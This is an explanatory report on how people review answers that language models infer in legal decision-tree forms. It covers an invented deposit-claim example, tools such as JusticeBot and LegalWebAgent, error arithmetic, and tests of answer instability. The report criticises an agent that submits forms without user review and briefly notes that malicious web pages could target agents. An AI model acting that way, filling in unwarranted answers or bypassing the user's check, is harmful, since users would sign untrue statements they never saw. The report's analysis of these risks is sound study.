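# Human review of AI-inferred answers in legal decision trees, forms and claims

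## How a model comes to answer questions in a legal decision tree

A legal decision tree is a legal rule written as a sequence of questions, in which each answer determines the next question or the result. Courts and legal aid groups build these trees into websites that help people without lawyers fill in forms. Until recently, users answered every question themselves. In some newer tools, the user describes what happened in their own words, and a large language model uses that description to answer some of the tree's questions. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text that can read and write prose. The user or a helper checks the model's answers before the form goes to a court or agency. Because these tools rely on that check, it matters how many wrong answers it catches and how much control it leaves the user over a document they will sign.

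### Trees and guided interviews

Under article 1971 of the Civil Code of Quebec, a landlord may end a lease if the tenant is frequently late with the rent and the landlord suffers serious injury as a result. *JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) splits this rule into two questions. The first is whether the tenant is frequently late. If the answer is yes, the second is whether the lateness has caused that injury. The requirements are cumulative, so the tree concludes that the lease can end only if both answers are yes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure in a tool for checking default judgments, which courts grant when the defendant never responds. The tool joins small requirements into larger ones with a logical AND, so a case that fails any one part fails the whole. In article 1971, "frequently"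 is what lawyers call an open-textured term, because the code does not fix how many late payments it takes and somebody has to judge.

A guided interview is an online questionnaire that asks a person such questions and fills in a legal form from the answers. Steenhuis, Colarusso and Willey (2023), in *Weaving Pathways for Justice with GPT*, say it consists of a document with fields, questions spread over screens, and rules that determine which follow-up questions appear and which boxes or paragraphs go into the document. In their Suffolk University lab's template, the questions lead to a preview, a review screen where the user can edit answers, and then the signature. Authors write these interviews in programs such as HotDocs, A2J Author and Docassemble, and the work is slow. One interview for tenants facing eviction in Massachusetts took about a year and came to 1,100 lines of Python code,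 6,141 lines of configuration text and 13 Word documents.

Most of these interviews serve self-represented litigants, people who take part in a court case without a lawyer. Roughly three quarters of American civil and family cases involve at least one, according to *Ensuring the Right to Be Heard*, from the court-reform institute IAALS. Organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation, the main federal funder of civil legal aid, turn away at least half of the requests they receive, as Glover notes in *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* (2025). Westermann and Benyekhlef report that people without help are often confused about which forms to fill in and which facts they need to prove. A guided interview gives them this information one question at a time. Courts also have reasons to like guided interviews, which the National Center for State Courts, in *Trends in State Courts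 2025* (2025), credits with producing accurate and complete documents without the repetition of paper forms.

*In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) reports that LawHelp Interactive, a free American service, has delivered over a million document packages in each of the last several years. When Massachusetts began to let people seal old eviction records in May 2025, more than 300 people completed the petition through a new guided interview in its first week, according to the State Justice Institute's *National Document Assembly Hosting and E-filing Initiative* (2026). Glover argues that such a tool should be compared with a bare PDF form, since few of its users would otherwise have a competent lawyer. That comparison is sensible for model-assisted versions too, because people filling in a PDF alone also tick wrong boxes.

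### Handing some of the questions to a model

Classical interviews are weakest when they present a large empty text box. Lauritsen and Westermann describe an interview for people in Washington State who want a court order against domestic violence. It guides them closely through the short questions but gives them little help when they have to write out what happened. Language models are good at this sort of material. Lauritsen and Westermann suggest that a model could help with the narrative and then show the person the draft with the question "Does this seem accurate and complete?" They also consider giving the model the definition of the whole interview as a script for a conversation.

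Systems divide the work between people and models in different ways. In *Dallma*, Westermann describes a framework in which legal experts write the template and its logical rules, and the user or a model fills in the information. *A Demonstration of a Semi-Structured Legal Reasoning Framework* (2026) explains that rule-based programs handle legal criteria and their connections well, while language models are more useful for open-textured terms. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) gives the model a larger role. In its test, which is built on eligibility rules for public benefits, the model asks the user questions until it reports that it is ready, then predicts whether the user qualifies. Steenhuis and colleagues are wary of letting a model run an entire form this way unless the form is very simple. They prefer to have the model draft the interview for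 a human to edit.

With a fixed tree, the same eight answers always produce the same result, and a lawyer can inspect the rules in advance. But *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), which argues for fixed rules in legal software, concedes that they guarantee a reproducible result only if the underlying material is correct. Fixed rules move errors to places where people can find them more easily, and if a model supplies the answers, those places include the answers.

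A tenant who answers the question "Did you give your landlord your new address in writing?" has to read the words "in writing", and may learn from them that writing matters. If the model answers for her, she may never read the question, even though she is the one person who knows the true answer. Review therefore has to catch mistakes and also restore some user agency, meaning the user's practical power to see, refuse, change and understand what is said in their name.

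How much human review must do depends on whether the model extracted its answer or inferred it. Extraction is copying into a field something that the user or a document states outright, such as a date. An inference is an answer the model gives to a question in the tree that the user has not answered directly. This follows the distinction between what is stated in a text and what a reader can infer from it, which De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues take from research on reading in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026). The distinction is a matter of degree, as Stramiglio, Schimmenti and colleagues show in *Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies* (2025) with examples about an invented woman. "Gaia works as a doctor at City Hospital" states her occupation. If the text instead says that she wears a white coat and sees patients daily, she is very probably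 a doctor. If it says that she runs through an emergency room looking at charts, her occupation is uncertain. In their test, which used synthetic biographies, a model returned no answer for 14.6% of the implicit texts and 1.3% of the explicit ones.

An unwarranted answer is worse than a blank, which is harmless because the interview can ask the user the question. Goodson and Lu (2023), in *Intention and Context Elicitation with Large Language Models*, observed that models of that time often assumed they had enough information when the client's account was still seriously ambiguous. Users also can't easily predict which gaps a model will fill. De Santis and colleagues compared two older models with human readers on 30 short passages and found that the models were more cautious than people about implied meaning in socially rich passages, while people became more cautious with short factual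 ones.

### A deposit claim in eight questions

An invented example, based on a much simplified version of the law, shows what can go wrong. Suppose a landlord must either return a tenant's deposit or send her a written list of deductions within 30 days. The 30 days begin only when she gives him her new address in writing. If he does neither in that time, he owes her twice the deposit. A tenant who still owes rent has to use another form.

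On 10 June a tenant types this into the website: "I rented the flat on Mill Street and paid a $1,200 deposit. I moved out on 31 March. When I handed back the keys I told him where I live now. He still has all my money. I never missed a rent payment." She gave the landlord her new address aloud and did not put it in writing. The model then works through the tree.

| Question | Words in the account | Model's answer | How the model got it |
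|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did you rent the home? | "I rented the flat on Mill Street" | Yes | Extraction |
| 2. Did you pay a deposit? | "paid a $1,200 deposit" | Yes, $1,200 | Extraction |
| 3. Have you moved out? | "I moved out on 31 March" | Yes, 31 March | Extraction |
| 4. Did you give the landlord your new address in writing? | "I told him where I live now" | Yes | Inference (false) |
| 5. Have more than 30 days passed since he received it? | "When I handed back the keys" | Yes | Inference, resting on answer 4 |
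| 6. Is he still holding any of the deposit? | "He still has all my money" | Yes | Extraction |
| 7. Did he send a written list of deductions within the 30 days? | None | No | Inference from silence |
| 8. Do you owe him rent? | "I never missed a rent payment" | No | Extraction |

The model's answer to question 4 is understandable, since plenty of people say "I told him" about a text message. But the tenant's account leaves open whether she gave notice in writing, and the model should have asked her. Its yes leads to question 5, which presupposes a written notice that does not exist. The model dates the notice to the handover of the keys, counts 71 days to 10 June, and answers yes again. The remaining answers are true, and the tree applies its rules correctly. It produces a claim for $2,400, with a paragraph stating that on 31 March the tenant gave the landlord written notice of her new address.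 She signs the claim, then loses at the hearing because she cannot produce the notice when the landlord asks to see it.

A no at question 4 would have ended the branch four questions early, on a page telling her to send the address in writing, keep a copy and come back after 30 days. The false answer therefore puts an untrue statement above her signature and keeps her from seeing the advice she needed, which she could have followed for the price of a stamp.

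Designers can show the user such an answer in a few ways. An inference flag is a visible mark showing that the model, not the user, supplied an answer or filled in a field. Nava, a public benefit corporation, has built a form-filling assistant for benefits caseworkers in California that flags the fields it filled and explains why it pulled certain data, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026). A source highlight marks the words in the user's account or a document that an answer is based on. Worledge and colleagues' tool highlights short quotations and tables in the original court filings.

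In the deposit claim, a flag on question 4 would direct the tenant's attention to the yes without showing her what was wrong with it. A highlight on "I told him where I live now", placed beside the words "in writing", might show her the problem. At question 7, the model inferred the answer from her silence, so there is nothing to highlight and only a flag could draw her attention to it. But if the website flags all eight answers because the model filled in all eight, the flag on question 4 no longer stands out.

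A highlight review is a checking step in which the user goes through flagged answers, source highlights or both before continuing. Instead of filling in an answer, a tool can also offer a targeted suggestion, which is a proposed answer, issue or follow-up question tied to one point in the tree that the user can accept or refuse. Here that might be, "It sounds as if you gave him your new address. Was that in writing?" An unnoticed error is a wrong answer that is still in the form after review, whichever method the tool uses.

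### Where the errors enter

Errors can get into the claim when the tenant writes her account or when the model reads it. The first kind is an input mistake, meaning a false, missing or misleading statement in what the user told the system. Suppose the landlord did send a list of deductions in April, but the tenant left it out because she thought it was nonsense. The "no" at question 7 is then false, though the model read her account reasonably. Such omissions are fairly common. In a small pilot for *LexPilot* (2026), laypeople left out about a third of the key details of a case. Source highlights do little to catch misstatements. If the tenant had typed 31 March instead of 31 May, the highlighted text would have matched the wrong date on the form.

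A wrong inference, like the one at question 4, arises when the model turns the account into answers. So does model variability, which means different answers to the same question from repeated runs, reworded input, or another model or version. If the tenant had written "I let him know my new address", the model might have answered no or left the question open. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models frequently answer a question correctly and then fail on a rewording with the same meaning, even with the random element in their output switched off. The model behind the website can also change. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) put the same insurance questions to a model in March and April 2026. Its accuracy rose from 96.6% to 100%, under the same model name and with no notice of a new version. Their company sells a fixed-rule engine as the alternative,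 so their wider conclusions call for some care. A court that had tested the tool in March would not have known about this improvement, or about a decline.

Running the model several times and distrusting any answer that changes will catch some wrong inferences but miss others. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a small model answered 30 questions about contracts twelve times each, under slightly different request conditions. It gave the same answer every time on 20 of them, and four of those 20 answers were wrong. A model that always reads "told" as "texted" would look just as dependable on question 4. The tenant sees only one run, so she can't tell whether the answer would change on another, and she can tell whether it is right only by checking it against what she remembers.

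### What review leaves behind

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on that checking. Let *e* be the share of yes/no questions that the model gets wrong. Let *c* be the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils by changing them. Errors that survive review make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all answers, and right answers turned wrong make up (1 − *e*)*f*, so the error rate after review is

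*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The formula is for yes/no questions because a reviewer who rejects a wrong yes must choose no, whereas a reviewer who rejects a wrong date may well enter another wrong date. Overreliance is accepting a model's wrong answer, and its rate is 1 − *c*. Underreliance is rejecting a model's correct answer, and its rate is *f*.

The more answers a form needs, the more likely it is to contain an error. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the general result that if *N* steps fail independently with the same probability, and the outcome is right only when every step is, the chance of a right outcome is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power *N*. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of questions and a path has eight questions. Without review, all eight answers are right 0.95⁸ of the time, or 66%. A reviewer who corrects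 half of the errors and spoils no right answers lowers the error rate per question to 2.5% and raises the share of error-free forms to 82%. If the reviewer also spoils 1% of the right answers, the error rate is 3.45% and the share of error-free forms is about 76%. That removes more than a third of the gain, because the model gives nineteen right answers for every wrong one. These values are illustrative. Tests of models alone can supply the model's error rate (*e*), but the share of errors that reviewers correct (*c*) and the share of right answers they spoil (*f*) have to come from experiments in which people review answers, some of them wrong.

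Whatever the true values are, review makes a form worse whenever *f* exceeds *ec*/(1 − *e*), which is about 2.6% in the example. This threshold falls as models improve. With a model that errs on 1% of questions, the reviewer who fixes half the errors and spoils 1% of the right answers would lower the share of clean forms from 92% to 89%, although a real reviewer might well learn to leave a better model's answers alone. Longer paths are also clean much less often. At a 5% error rate per question, a path of twenty questions is clean 36% of the time.

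The weak point of this argument is its assumption that errors are independent. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) call the same argument brittle when it is applied to the individual words a model produces, and argue that reliability over long texts depends on a few decision points. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured models on long repetitive tasks and found that earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones, and that accuracy could drop sharply where the simple formula predicts a smooth decline. Dependence can also increase the share of forms without errors. If all the errors fell in the same 5% of forms, the other 95% would be clean, with the same *e*. In the deposit claim, answer 5 was wrong only because answer 4 was, so a tenant who corrected answer 4 would have removed both errors.

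The formula can also understate how many forms will be wrong, because *e* leaves out input mistakes if a test marks the model's answers against the written account. In addition, *c* is an average across different kinds of error. If wrong rent figures and wrong inferences about written notice were equally common, a reviewer who corrected all of the former and none of the latter would have a *c* of 50%, but would not have helped the tenant at question 4.

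## Ways of showing inferences to the user: what the built tools do

The tenant in the deposit claim can correct the false answer about written notice only if the website gives her a reason to look at it. Some of the tools researchers have built ask the user every question, so there are no model answers to check. Others fill in part of the form first, and one of these submits the form without pausing for the user to read it.

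### JusticeBot and its suggestion box

The Cyberjustice Laboratory in Montreal launched JusticeBot with Quebec's housing tribunal in July 2021. A landlord or tenant picks a problem from a list and answers questions one at a time. When the site asks whether a tenant is "frequently" late with the rent, it also shows up to five past cases in which the judge found the lateness frequent and up to five in which the judge did not. Seven late payments in 12 months were enough in one case, and two in three months were too few in another. Westermann and Benyekhlef treat the user's answer as a hypothesis about what a judge would find. After the last question, the user gets legal information, the outcomes of similar cases and possible next steps. The user can also return to an earlier question to see how a different answer would change their rights.

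Westermann (2023), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Increase Access to Justice*, calls this augmented intelligence, because the tool adds to what users know and leaves the decisions to them. It takes more effort from users, who have to read cases and compare them with their own situation. Westermann and Benyekhlef accept this as a deliberate trade-off and concede that a user who misjudges a criterion may get inaccurate information. So a tool without model inferences can still produce wrong answers. The fair comparison for a model's error rate is the rate at which people get the same questions wrong by themselves, which nobody has measured for JusticeBot.

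By May 2023 JusticeBot's tree contained 127 blocks for legal criteria and 146 for conclusions, and people had used it more than 20,000 times. Al Haider, in *AI and A2J webinar series*, later put the number above 35,000. Almost 90% of users came from the tribunal's website. Of the 35 people who answered a survey at the end of the path, 63% said JusticeBot gave them the information they needed to understand their situation, 66% said it gave them a good understanding of possible next steps, and 89% would recommend it. People who finish a path and then volunteer for a survey are probably more satisfied than other users. The survey did not test whether users had answered the legal questions correctly.

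Over one 60-day period, 52% of tenants and 52% of landlords chose "Other" from the list of problems and so never reached those questions. Many of them then described a problem that JusticeBot did cover. In 2023 Westermann, Meeùs and colleagues, in *Narratives to Legal Issues with Language Models*, added a text box for these users. While a user types "I am cold", the site displays three suggestions. Each has a link, an action the user could take, and a short factual explanation, such as "You may have issues with heating or insulation". The user only has to decide whether the explanation fits their situation, which requires no legal knowledge.

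For each legal issue the tool can suggest, the researchers wrote between three and nine descriptions that a tenant might type, such as "I need to wear a jacket indoors". A sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of 512 numbers, gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. The program encodes what the user types in the box, finds the closest stored descriptions and shows the three legal issues attached to them. Because the model only selects from stored issues and doesn't write text, it can suggest the wrong issue but can't generate a new one.

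The researchers tested the box on descriptions from people who had chosen "Other". When the tool stored only the researchers' own examples, the right issue was among its three suggestions for 54.8% of descriptions. Adding other users' descriptions raised this to 93.5%, with the right issue in first place for 74.5%. Everyone who asked about subletting would have seen the right suggestion, but about 30% of those who asked about transferring a lease would not. The test covered only problems that the tool could handle. A user with any other problem would have received three irrelevant suggestions and would have had to recognise that they were irrelevant. A current language model would probably match descriptions to issues better than this encoder did, so the interaction is now more interesting than the scores.

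A user can ignore the suggestions and choose from the ordinary list of problems, which stays on the page. If the user accepts a suggestion, its link can lead into the middle of a path, skipping questions that the description seems to have answered already. The explanation about heating lets the user check the issue, but it might not mention the answers assumed for the skipped questions. In the deposit claim, the suggestion "Your landlord seems to be keeping your deposit" would be correct. But if its link went straight to question 6, a tenant who clicked it would also accept the false yes at question 4 without seeing the question.

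### Tools that fill in answers first

In Dallma ("Document Automation, Large Language Model Assisted"), the user or a model fills the slots in a template written by a legal expert. Al Haider describes it as an early-stage project that concentrates on forms. *A Demonstration of a Semi-Structured Legal Reasoning Framework* presents the combination of fixed rules and a model as a way to reduce the risk of hallucinations, plausible statements that a model makes up. This protects the fixed parts of the template, because a model that fills a slot cannot rewrite the rule around it. But if the slot for whether written notice was given contains a wrong "yes", the template would still produce a well-drafted false paragraph. Because each piece of information has its own slot, a developer could record who filled each one and flag the model's entries. Westermann's outline of the framework does not specify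 how the review step would work.

A related design lets users reach a rule engine through conversation. CrossJustice is a European platform on the rights of suspects and accused people in criminal proceedings. Its rules, written in the logic-programming language Prolog, encode EU directives and the national laws that implement them. On the original site, users select the facts of their case from a list. An earlier project on the platform, *Large Language Models and Explainable Law* (2023), used a model to explain the engine's conclusions in plain language. *ALEXChat* (Billi, Parenti and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model to collect the facts. The user describes the case in ordinary words, the model extracts the relevant facts, and the rules determine which rights apply. The chatbot can then explain why a right applies and how a particular country implements it. In the last phase, which Billi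 and colleagues call scenario expansion, it tells the user about further conditions that could make other rights apply.

ALEXChat's design requires all legal information to come from the rule engine. Billi and colleagues also kept the instructions for conversation separate from those for legal tasks, and observed far fewer errors in how the model reported the engine's results, though they give no figures. These measures keep the model from inventing law but do little to prevent invented facts, because the model supplies the facts itself. The explanations might still help. If a similar chatbot told the tenant, "You can claim double the deposit because you gave your landlord your new address in writing", she would see the false premise stated plainly. If the model had instead left question 4 blank, the chatbot could use scenario expansion to tell her that written notice would make the claim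 available.

*LegalWebAgent* (Tan and Benyekhlef, 2025) describes an agent that does nearly everything for the user. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions, here in a web browser. The user types a request. The Ask module interprets the request and draws up a plan, the Browse module reads each page and picks the next action, and the Act module clicks, types and scrolls until the task is finished. For a form, these actions include the final submission, after which the user receives a message such as "Form submitted successfully" with a confirmation number. The software draws numbered boxes around the buttons and fields on every page to help the model choose among them, but it gives the user no comparable marks on the answers.

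Tan and Benyekhlef tested three models on 15 tasks based on the needs of people in Quebec, and did not intervene after the first request. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 each completed 13 tasks (86.7%), and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 12 (80%). Twelve of the tasks involved finding information or services. Two were appointment bookings; Claude completed both, and the other models completed one each. Only one task was a form, on an imitation court website that the researchers had built to avoid wasting public resources, and all three models completed it. Newer agents would probably do better overall. But completing the form is little evidence of how well an agent infers answers, because the researchers specified the personal details in advance. The agent had to enter them in the right fields, including a calendar, but did not have to decide whether "I told him" meant "in writing". Tan and Benyekhlef call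 the work experimental and want security reviews before anyone deploys it, partly because a website could show agents a malicious page that humans never see.

The table compares how four of the tools handle review. Dallma is absent because its outline does not settle these points.

| Tool | How the user learns of an inference | Source words | If the user does nothing | If the user changes an answer |
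|---|---|---|---|---|
| JusticeBot | The model makes none | Summaries of past cases accompany vague legal terms | The question stays unanswered | The user can go back and see the effect on their rights |
| Suggestion box | A factual explanation accompanies each suggestion | The user's text has no highlights | The ordinary list remains | The design has no stated rule for skipped questions |
| ALEXChat | The chatbot can explain why a right applies, but the design has no stated mark for extracted facts | The design has no stated highlighting | The design has no stated confirmation step | The user can ask for clarification, but the design has no stated rule for reopening questions |
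| LegalWebAgent | The agent reports after it has finished | The agent shows none beside its entries | The agent submits the form | The workflow has no pause for changes before submission |

The third point, what happens when the user does nothing, probably matters most for a hurried tenant. If the tool treats her silence as consent, the form is completed with whatever the model inferred, whereas a question left unanswered is one she has to deal with sooner or later.

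A working prototype shows that developers can build a design, but not that the design reduces errors. The JusticeBot survey measured satisfaction, the suggestion box test measured agreement with labels that researchers had assigned, and LegalWebAgent's score counted completed tasks. None of these results gives *c*, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer corrects.

### Noticing a choice and judging it

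Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024), in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, offer a standard for comparing such designs before anyone has measured how many errors users catch with them. A program that uses AI makes choices on the user's behalf, and some are wrong, or wrong for that particular user. An interface is AI-resilient if it helps people notice those choices and gives them enough context to judge them. Older design guidelines recommend making it easy to dismiss or correct what an AI system has done, but Glassman and colleagues point out that users have to notice a mistake before they can correct it.

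They distinguish several ways of missing a choice, and most of them could happen in the deposit claim. If the website skips question 4, the tenant cannot see the choice. If the yes appears in a column of eight answers, she may well overlook it. If the draft claim states that she gave written notice on 31 March, she may take the sentence for standard wording and not realise that a program chose it. She may also know that the model filled in the form and still click through, as most people do with terms and conditions. A flag addresses the second and third problems, but it does nothing about a question that never appears on the page and little to stop her clicking through from fatigue.

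Once the tenant has noticed the answer, she needs enough context to form her own opinion of it. Glassman and colleagues distinguish this context from an explanation of the model's reasoning. "You told him where you live now" explains why the model answered yes, but she can agree with that explanation even though the answer is false. A confidence score gives no protection when the model is confidently wrong. Glassman and colleagues also reject letting the AI decide which of its choices a person needs to see, since it can be wrong about that too.

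This objection is a problem for inference flags. A website can flag every answer the model supplied, as Nava's benefits assistant does with the fields it fills, and this requires no further judgement from the model. But in the deposit claim, five of the eight flags would then mark answers that the tenant stated outright. To flag only the inferences, someone or something has to separate them from the extractions, and in practice that will often be the model. If it reads "told" as "wrote", it may classify answer 4 as an extraction and leave the most damaging answer on the form unflagged.

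*AI-Resilient Interfaces* gives an example of a source highlight helping a user catch a misleading answer. Glassman searched Google for the chance of having twins at different ages. An AI-generated answer gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for women over 35, and a second automatic answer further down repeated the numbers from the same website. The rates seemed surprisingly high to her but plausible, because she vaguely remembered that older mothers have more twins. When she followed a link, the browser scrolled to the relevant passage and highlighted it. From the nearby text, she learned that the figures applied only to women who had used assisted reproduction, and that the rate for those under 35 was even higher. The quoted numbers were accurate, so a quotation without the surrounding text would have misled her too. This is one researcher's anecdote, and the highlight helped only because she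 was curious enough to click the link.

In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) demonstrated three prototypes to 22 legal professionals with an average of 16.5 years in the field. One prototype was a reading aid that keeps the whole text on the page and fades the words that a model considers less important. Fourteen participants compared this aid with AI-generated summaries. Ten preferred the faded text, mostly because they could check the original without leaving the page. One of them objected to summaries because "I don't know what got left out". The other four preferred summaries, and one of these found the faded words hard to ignore and kept trying to read everything.

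Several participants worried that the fading would make them miss a small word with large consequences, such as "at least", or the difference between "must" and "may". One lawyer, who reads every word of a document, called the aid "totally useless". Another participant wanted tools to link each answer to the exact passage behind it. Several insisted that a person review whatever a tool produces before it goes to anyone else. The participants were experienced readers of legal documents, but the prototypes contained research papers on computing. After the first session, participants watched and discussed a demonstration instead of trying the tools themselves. The interviews are good evidence of what lawyers would want from a review screen, but Swoopes and colleagues did not measure whether any of the designs helped participants find a mistake.

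An earlier version of the reading aid let readers hide the faded words. Glassman and colleagues say that this removed its resilience, because readers cannot notice that a hidden word should have stayed. A review page that shows only the flagged answers has the same defect. If the model fails to flag answer 4, the tenant needs some other way to come across it.

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, write about judges who consult chatbots. A chat window gives one answer and hides how much the answers vary from run to run. Seeing even a bad answer can anchor a person's judgement, so that their later thinking stays close to it. The paper recommends showing several outputs side by side. For question 4, six runs of "yes" and four of "unclear" would give the tenant good reason to stop and think. Ten runs of "yes" would reassure her even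 though that answer is false.

### Two ways to review the deposit claim

If the website uses a highlight review, it displays question 4 in full, with the model's yes and a flag beside it. The tenant's account appears below, with "I told him where I live now" highlighted. She has to keep the answer, change it or mark it as uncertain before she can continue. Her account is only 43 words long, so the page can show all of it, and the lawyers' fear of losing something in a long document hardly applies. Because she wrote the account herself, she is more likely to miss words in the question. A good version of this page would therefore emphasise "in writing" as well as her own sentence, and include a note on whether a text message counts.

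If she changes the answer to no, the website must discard answers 5 to 8, withdraw the draft claim and show her the page about sending her address. If she can correct only the finished document, she might delete the sentence about written notice from the preview but leave the yes in the tree. The site would then still produce a claim for $2,400, without the fact that the claim depends on.

A later answer can also be wrong when the earlier one is right. Suppose the tenant gave her address aloud in March and then texted it to the landlord on 20 May, in a place where a text message counts as writing. At question 4, she remembers the text and correctly keeps the yes. But the 30 days run from 20 May, and by 10 June only 21 have passed. The model's yes at question 5 is therefore false, because the model counted from the day she returned the keys. A website that reopens later questions only when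 an answer changes would miss this error. It should ask for the date of the written notice when she confirms answer 4, then recalculate answer 5. Highlighting "When I handed back the keys" at question 5 would give her another chance to spot the wrong date.

With a targeted suggestion, the website leaves the answer to question 4 blank and asks the tenant whether she gave the address in writing. She can choose yes, no or "I'm not sure", and if she does nothing, the claim does not proceed. This avoids influencing her with a yes that is already on the page. Systems that ask clarifying questions work in much the same way. However, a program may offer the suggestion only where the model flags an answer as uncertain. If the model interpreted "told" as "texted" with high confidence, it would fill in yes without asking her.

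The lawyer who writes the tree can avoid this dependence by reserving certain questions for the user, even when the story seems clear. Question 4 is an obvious choice because the whole claim depends on it. Question 7 is another because her account doesn't mention it, which leaves nothing to highlight. Each reserved question reduces the time the model was supposed to save, and a website that reserved all eight would work like JusticeBot.

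## Tests of models alone: wrong inferences and changing answers

The number of errors a reviewer has to catch depends on how often the model is wrong. Researchers usually measure this by testing the model alone on legal problems with known answers. Most published scores are for models that developers have since replaced, so the kinds of error found in older tests are more useful than the percentages.

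### Screening tenants in Missouri

Legal aid programmes in Missouri choose housing cases by written intake rules, which can change from week to week as grants start and end. *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) presents a website that tells tenants whether their local programme will probably take their case. Ordinary code checks the formal requirements, such as where the tenant lives. For everything else, GPT-4-turbo receives the programme's full rules and the tenant's description of the problem. It then replies that the tenant qualifies or does not qualify, or asks a follow-up question, up to a limit of ten. The rules are short but dense. Mid-Missouri's, for example, list 12 grounds for accepting a housing case in 1,437 characters.

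The researchers applied the rules of three programmes to 16 invented scenarios, which made 48 pairs. The right first reply was to accept in 18 pairs, to refuse in 25 and to ask a question in five. They tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, whose F1 scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a model's verdicts of each kind that are right with the share of cases of that kind that it finds. GPT-4-turbo scored highest, and disagreed with the answer key on nine pairs. The researchers traced two of these disagreements to mistakes in their key, one to an ambiguous rule and six to real errors by the model, or one error for every eight pairs tested.

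The other seven models, including some that ranked above GPT-4-turbo on general leaderboards, disagreed with the key on 31% to 44% of pairs. Steenhuis and Westermann attribute this to having refined the instructions on GPT-4-turbo. If they are right, a legal aid office that switches to a newer model but keeps its old instructions may get worse answers.

Several of the mistakes would be easy to make at a busy intake desk. GPT-4-turbo overlooked Mid-Missouri's rule that a deposit dispute must concern more than $300. It also missed the urgency implied by "facing eviction" and the hint of a trial date in "I need help fighting this in court". Across all eight models, the researchers counted 83 needless follow-up questions, 49 wrong acceptances and three wrong refusals. They had written the instructions to avoid turning away people who qualify, which is sensible for screening because a wrongly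 accepted tenant goes on to a full intake with a human. A form has no such second stage, so a model with the same leaning toward acceptance would answer yes to question 4 of the deposit claim, and the next person to examine that answer might be the judge.

A supervising attorney also read 11 trial conversations between the website and a simulated tenant. The attorney marked the overall result as correct in 73% of them and found missed follow-up questions in 63%, but rated satisfaction with the tool five out of five. Steenhuis and Westermann suspect that the attorney wanted enough detail to decide whether to represent the tenant, which was more than the tool was designed to collect.

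### Filling gaps in a document

Lauritsen and Westermann tested a different skill, using the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. They wrote 15 flawed texts, five each for a letter to a landlord, a sale contract and an employment contract. The model had to ask for any missing information. The researchers then supplied answers and told it to produce a corrected document.

| Document | Questions covered every gap | Corrected text met the instructions | No invented facts |
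|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a landlord | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sale contract | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Employment contract | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Each row covers five texts, so a single document moves a score by 20 points, but the employment contract result is still informative. The instructions fixed the wording, left slots for names and pay, and required one section only if the employee had a right to seminar days. The model asked for everything it needed and made nothing up, but four of the five contracts broke the instructions. Conventional template software assembles such contracts reliably, which is a good reason to let the model collect the facts and leave the assembly to the template. The researchers counted only entirely new facts as inventions, so a "yes" inferred from no more than "I told him" might have passed their check.

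### Where newer models still fail

By 2026 the strongest models had stopped making many of these errors, at least when the facts were supplied in structured fields. In the benchmark by Simpson and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models each decided all 43 cases on the English-language requirement for British citizenship correctly. Their mistakes mostly involved rules with exceptions to exceptions. An invented spacecraft law required 500 flight hours and a licence, exempted anyone aged 60 or over, withdrew that exemption for orbital missions, and exempted pilots with 1,000 hours whatever their age. On every run in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours, apparently because it treated the 1,000-hour exemption as part of the age exemption.

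Simpson and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the model to consider every exemption separately. Wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but wrong approvals rose from zero to 20. The fixed rules of a legal decision tree avoid this problem, but the model still has to turn a person's story into those fields, a step this benchmark left out.

### The same question, twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) is the standard reference on how a model's answers vary between repeated runs. They condensed 500 US federal appeals court decisions, each with one dissenting judge, into five paragraphs each and asked models which party should win. They gave each model every question 20 times in identical words, and counted a model as unstable on a question if even one answer differed from the rest.

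Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers in each pair gave different weight to the same considerations. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a paper on using models to interpret ordinary words, points out that deciding who wins a case requires an account of every issue in it, a much larger task than answering one focused question. Instability on a question like "Was the notice in writing?" is therefore likely to be lower, though nobody seems to have measured it on a working guided interview.

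All these runs used temperature 0, which developers often choose in the hope of repeatable answers. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time and calculates a probability for every candidate. Temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. Answers can still vary because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which a chip adds the terms. A commercial service may also send identical requests to different machines. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny discrepancy can change which one is picked, and that choice affects all the text that follows. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme name rounding, hardware and parallel processing as possible causes, but could not test them on closed systems. Some models don't offer temperature 0. OpenAI's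 o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received.

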